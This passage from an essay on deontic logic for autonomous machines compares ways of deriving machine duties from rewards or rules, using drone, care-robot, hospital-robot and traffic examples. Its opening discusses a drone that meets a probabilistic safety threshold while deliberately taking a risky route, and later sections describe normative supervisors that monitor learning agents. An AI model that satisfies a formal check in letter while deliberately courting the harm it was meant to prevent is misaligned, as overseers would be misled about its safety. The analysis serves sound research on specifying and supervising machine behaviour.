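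The formula also places no limits on what happens in the remaining cases. Suppose the drone tossed a weighted coin before take-off, deliberately took the short route over the playground on a quarter of its flights, and followed the most cautious policy on the rest. It would meet the threshold of 0.75 and have a utility of about 118, roughly what the alternating-gradient method achieved. The designers introduced the threshold to allow for wind, but the formula treats a crossing the drone chose the same as one the wind caused. Makarova and Abbas's restriction to deterministic policies rules out this coin toss, but not a risky route that satisfies the formula.

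Designers can narrow this freedom with further formulas. They could forbid the drone from choosing a move towards the playground when another move is available. This rule applies to the drone's commands, so it needs no allowance for wind. They could also set a stricter threshold for worse outcomes, such as a spill over the playground. Since PCTL formulas can contain other PCTL formulas, designers could also require that whenever the drone is over the playground, it leaves within two steps with probability at least 0.9.

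## Where the obligations come from: values or given rules

The drone's designers forbade it to fly over the playground based on their own moral judgement, as its rewards implied no such rule. In DAU and EAU, however, all duties follow from values, which is the basis of the main objection to using these logics for machines.

### The objection

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent ought to see to something if all its optimal actions or strategies guarantee it.
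2. Once the tree and the probabilities are fixed, the value function alone determines what is optimal.
3. Any assignment of numbers to histories counts as a value function.
4. To work out a machine's duties, engineers use the values that the machine itself maximises.

When a machine's duties are derived from its own values, it meets all of them if it always acts optimally by those values. This holds however bad the values are, because bad values produce bad duties.

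The drone's most rewarding policy crosses the playground on nearly every flight, so under EAU the drone has a strategic obligation to cross it with a probability of, say, at least 0.9. A drone that had learned badly and detoured around the playground would violate this obligation.

The first three premises belong to the logic, but the fourth is only about how people use it. Horty's value function ranks histories as better or worse, and DAU does not assume that agents pursue the better ones. If the values reflected the interests of everyone affected, a machine with a different reward function could break its duties. However, someone would have to supply those values, whereas EAU is convenient because it uses rewards a learning agent already has. Any flaws in the values would also still carry over to the duties.

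### Using the logic as a test

Defenders can reply that the logic shows designers what their values imply. The drone's rewards look harmless, and the problem appears only in the duty derived from them. Shea-Blymyer hopes that deontic logic will help designers explain why an agent judged an action optimal. He also criticises adding ethical guidelines to a utility function as extra terms, because this provides no clear way to work out how the norms interact.

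Designers can also list the duties a machine must have, check that it has each one, and change the rewards if any is missing. The drone would fail this check.

This is a good use of the logic, but much of the objection still holds. The designers' list has to come from somewhere other than the rewards, so the rewards are no longer the source of the duties that matter. A machine that passes the check has the duties on the list, but the same rewards may also give it duties that nobody thought to look for, like the overtaking car's duty to save energy.

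### Two reward functions

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas separate a machine's mission from its norms. They imagine a home care robot that has to make breakfast, help someone shower and remind them to take medication. Its reward function favours finishing quickly. But breakfast should follow the shower on most days, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. They think it would be hard to design a reward that balances speed against these norms, so they state the norms in the deontic logic of Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU).

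In EAU, obligations still depend on values. Makarova and Abbas therefore assume a second, implicit reward function, R_d, from which the norms would follow. The robot then has to find the policy that gets the most reward under R among those that are best under R_d. Nobody writes R_d down, and the algorithm uses only the formula inside the obligation.

It is doubtful that a suitable R_d always exists. Makarova and Abbas say that satisfying the obligation means, by definition, acting optimally according to R_d, but the definition supports only the claim that acting optimally satisfies the obligation. For example, a car that reverses onto the pavement meets its duty not to pass, but its action is far from optimal.

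To make the two equivalent, R_d would have to rate all compliant policies equally and above all others. This is impossible for the drone's threshold of 0.75 if the drone may toss a coin before take-off to choose between the cautious policy and the short route. With a suitably weighted coin, this mixed policy complies, so it must have the same expected value as the cautious policy. But its value is an average of the cautious policy's value and the short route's, so the short route must have that value too, although it does not comply. Makarova and Abbas avoid this argument by excluding random policies.

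Other researchers have proved that rewards for individual steps cannot capture some LTL requirements, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same holds for PCTL. If so, R_d would have to assign values to whole histories, and a designer would need a criterion for assigning them. The obvious criterion is the norm itself, stated in logic, but that would be circular because the best histories are supposed to define the duties. They admit that using the norm this way seems to make a deontic value function unnecessary, which would contradict the basic premise of stit logics that obligations derive from utilities.

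Changing the drone's policy does not solve the problem either. The retrained drone does what the designers' rule requires, but its duties under the original rewards depend on the most rewarding policy, which is still to cross the playground. By that standard, the safer drone violates its duty. To create a duty to avoid the playground within EAU, the designers have to change the rewards.

Researchers are still developing logics that start from values. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives obligations from the actions with the highest expected "deontic value" when agents interact and have incomplete information. As the term "deontic" indicates, these values are meant to be normative, but someone still has to choose them.

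### A conflict of duties

Suppose a hospital robot sees two patients, Ann and Ben, fall at the same moment. It can help only one of them, and nobody else is near. Helping either is worth 10 and helping neither is worth 0. Both ways of helping are optimal, so in DAU the robot ought to help Ann or Ben, but it has no duty to help either one in particular. If it helps Ann, it has not failed Ben in any way that DAU can express.

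If helping Ben is worth only 9, the robot ought to help Ann. Because it can't help both, it also ought to see to it that it does not help Ben.

A designer might instead write down both duties as premises. These premises contradict each other in DAU, as Yara's two promises do, so any conclusion follows from them, including a duty to help nobody.

"Help Ann or Ben" is a good instruction. The values can also ensure that the robot does the right thing next, since it ought to call a nurse for Ben if the histories on which it then does so are worth more. But DAU leaves out the reason, which is that the robot owed Ben help and did not give it. This omission matters most when a designer starts with a rulebook whose rules sometimes conflict.

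DAU has similar trouble with duties that nobody can meet. Shea-Blymyer uses an example about holiday cottages: there must be no fence, if there is a fence it must be white, and there is a fence. DAU can express all three statements as long as the owner can still avoid having a fence. Once the fence is inevitable, DAU makes it obligatory, which contradicts the first rule.

Shea-Blymyer considers three remedies, each of which has a cost:

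- A rule could lapse when nobody can meet it. But then we may be unable to tell whether someone broke the rule or had permission to ignore it.
- One duty could outweigh the other. But DAU already ranks outcomes, so he thinks this would only move the dilemma elsewhere.
- A paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, could accept both duties. But it gives up some commonly accepted principles of reasoning.

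### Ideal choices without numbers

Designers can use stit logic without assigning numerical utilities. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) directly marks some of each agent's choices as ideal, as in the example of the cyclists who must keep left. Van Berkel and Lyon argue that every available utility function has its own drawbacks, and they want a logic that does not depend on any particular one.

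The marks can differ freely from one moment to the next. For the overtaking car, an engineer can mark staying behind as ideal now and getting back as ideal later, without assigning values to whole histories. But the two duties then no longer follow from a single ranking, so the engineer has to justify each mark separately.

The same formulas are valid with marks as with numerical values. In van Berkel and Lyon's proof, however, values may change along a history, whereas Horty's are fixed, so the proof doesn't show that fixed values would always be enough.

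The logic also can't represent Ann and Ben's case any better than DAU can, because every agent must have an ideal choice at every moment and "ought" still implies "can". If the rulebook requires the robot to help both patients, the engineer has no choice to mark as ideal.

### Rules with exceptions

In DAU, a duty that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, but under traffic rules new facts can cancel a duty. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. An automated car also needs definitions under which turning right counts as proceeding and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

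Neufeld uses defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rules. Strict rules hold without exception. Defeasible rules hold unless something overrides them. Defeaters prove nothing themselves but can stop a defeasible rule from applying. Here the prohibition is a defeasible rule and the permission is a defeater. If the designer adds that a turn is safe unless something counts as unsafe, a program reaches these conclusions at a red light:

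| Planned action | Does the exception apply? | Is the action forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | no | yes |
| Turn right with nothing nearby | yes | no |
| Turn right half a metre from a pedestrian | no | yes |

DAU has no counterpart to "counts as" rules. Its weak permission is only the absence of a contrary duty, whereas this permission is an explicit exception that cancels a prohibition.

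Neufeld turns the logic into a normative supervisor, a separate program that monitors a learning agent. In each state, the supervisor translates the agent's observations into facts and passes them, along with the rules, to a theorem prover. A 2021 version blocked forbidden actions. The 2022 version instead punishes the agent during training whenever it can prove that the chosen action was forbidden.

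Neufeld tested this on a simplified Pac-Man game in which one rule required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and others defined the word. The agent learned the same behaviour as under a direct ban on eating ghosts. She reports that the size of the punishment made no difference.

A supervised agent can break its duties while maximising its score, because the duties don't come from the score. This answers the objection about value functions, although bad rules still produce bad duties. The supervisor can also handle the case of Ann and Ben. If no action complies, the 2021 version rates actions by how much of the rulebook they violate. If each broken duty counts equally, helping only Ann or only Ben violates one duty and helping neither violates two. The robot therefore helps one of them, and there is a record of the duty it broke. But if the designer gives Ann priority, the rule about Ann overrides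 the rule about Ben, and the program no longer derives an obligation to help Ben.

However, the language has no operators for time or for what an action guarantees. A rule in it can forbid a car to pull out, but can't directly require the car to guarantee a safe gap from now on, whatever other drivers do. Sensors are also critical because the program assumes a turn is safe unless proved otherwise, so it permits the turn if they miss a pedestrian.

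Answer set programming, in which a program searches for all solutions that satisfy a set of rules, is another way to handle exceptions. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats obligations as constraints on the solutions. It also separates two inferences that are easy to confuse in Chisholm's puzzle. Given the rule "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them", we might conclude that he ought to tell them because he does go, or because he ought to go. The first inference is invalid in DAU as long as he can still choose otherwise, while a designer using answer set programming can write either one explicitly. But an ordinary constraint eliminates every solution that violates it, so the designer needs something weaker to describe what should happen after a breach.

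### Harm as a means

Two actions can have the same outcomes and still seem morally different. Suppose a runaway truck is about to hit five people. A traffic-control system can divert the truck onto a side road, where it will hit one person, or it can push an occupied car into the truck's path, which will stop the truck but injure the car's driver. If the resulting histories have the same value, DAU treats the two actions alike.

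The doctrine of double effect distinguishes them by asking whether the harm is a means to the good result or only a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalise it in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They allow an action under these conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
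- Its benefits outweigh its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

DAU cannot express intention or the difference between a means and a side effect. A designer could give a lower value to histories on which someone is used as a means, but would have to apply the doctrine of double effect to assign those values, before using the logic.

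The hardest part is defining "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test for it by removing all statements about the objects involved in the harm. If the good result no longer follows, the harm was a means to it. The answer depends on how the designer words the harm. If the designer describes the harm in the second option as "the driver is injured", the test removes only the driver. The empty car still stops the truck, so the injury is a side effect. If the designer writes "the car is crushed with the driver inside", the test removes the car too. The truck then hits the five people, so the harm is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their definition is far from perfect.

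Their method also relies on value functions, because someone has to assign a utility to each effect. The third condition requires access to the machine's intentions. They say the method works with any system that exposes a few parameters, but a neural network trained only on rewards may have nothing that clearly counts as an intention. They leave the last condition for future work because it requires computationally difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

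### Known paradoxes and newer machines

Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) write in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the proceedings of deontic logic's main conference, that machine ethics seems to have overlooked deontic paradoxes and conflicts between norms. They consider these problems serious enough to affect whether truly autonomous ethical machines are possible.

This remark comes from an editorial preface, has no survey to support it, and is too harsh on some of the work on driving. Shea-Blymyer discusses both dilemmas and contrary-to-duty obligations. But Makarova and Abbas say they are not yet concerned with conflicts between norms. The drone's checkpoint rule, which let it cross the playground without any inspection on 74 percent of flights, is also a bad translation of a conditional duty, and how to translate such duties is one of the oldest problems in the field.

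Recent studies of language models mostly examine how models reason and write about duties. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models draw correct conclusions from sentences such as "it is obligatory that A", including cases like Ross's paradox and free-choice permission. Its formulas apply "obligatory" and "permissible" to whole sentences and have no agency operator. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how words such as "must" affect models' moral judgements. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) finds that AI-generated text uses such words less often than contemporary human writing does. None of these studies specifies what a model acting on someone's behalf must bring about, though other researchers may be working on that.

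DAU would be hard to apply to such an agent, which may have no explicit value function and no finite list of actions. Neufeld points out that a normative supervisor does not require a model of the environment, only a way to label each state with the facts that hold in it. The supervisor could check each action a language model proposed, such as sending an email, against a rulebook. The labelling would be the difficult part, because a program would have to decide whether a particular email counts as disclosing personal data.
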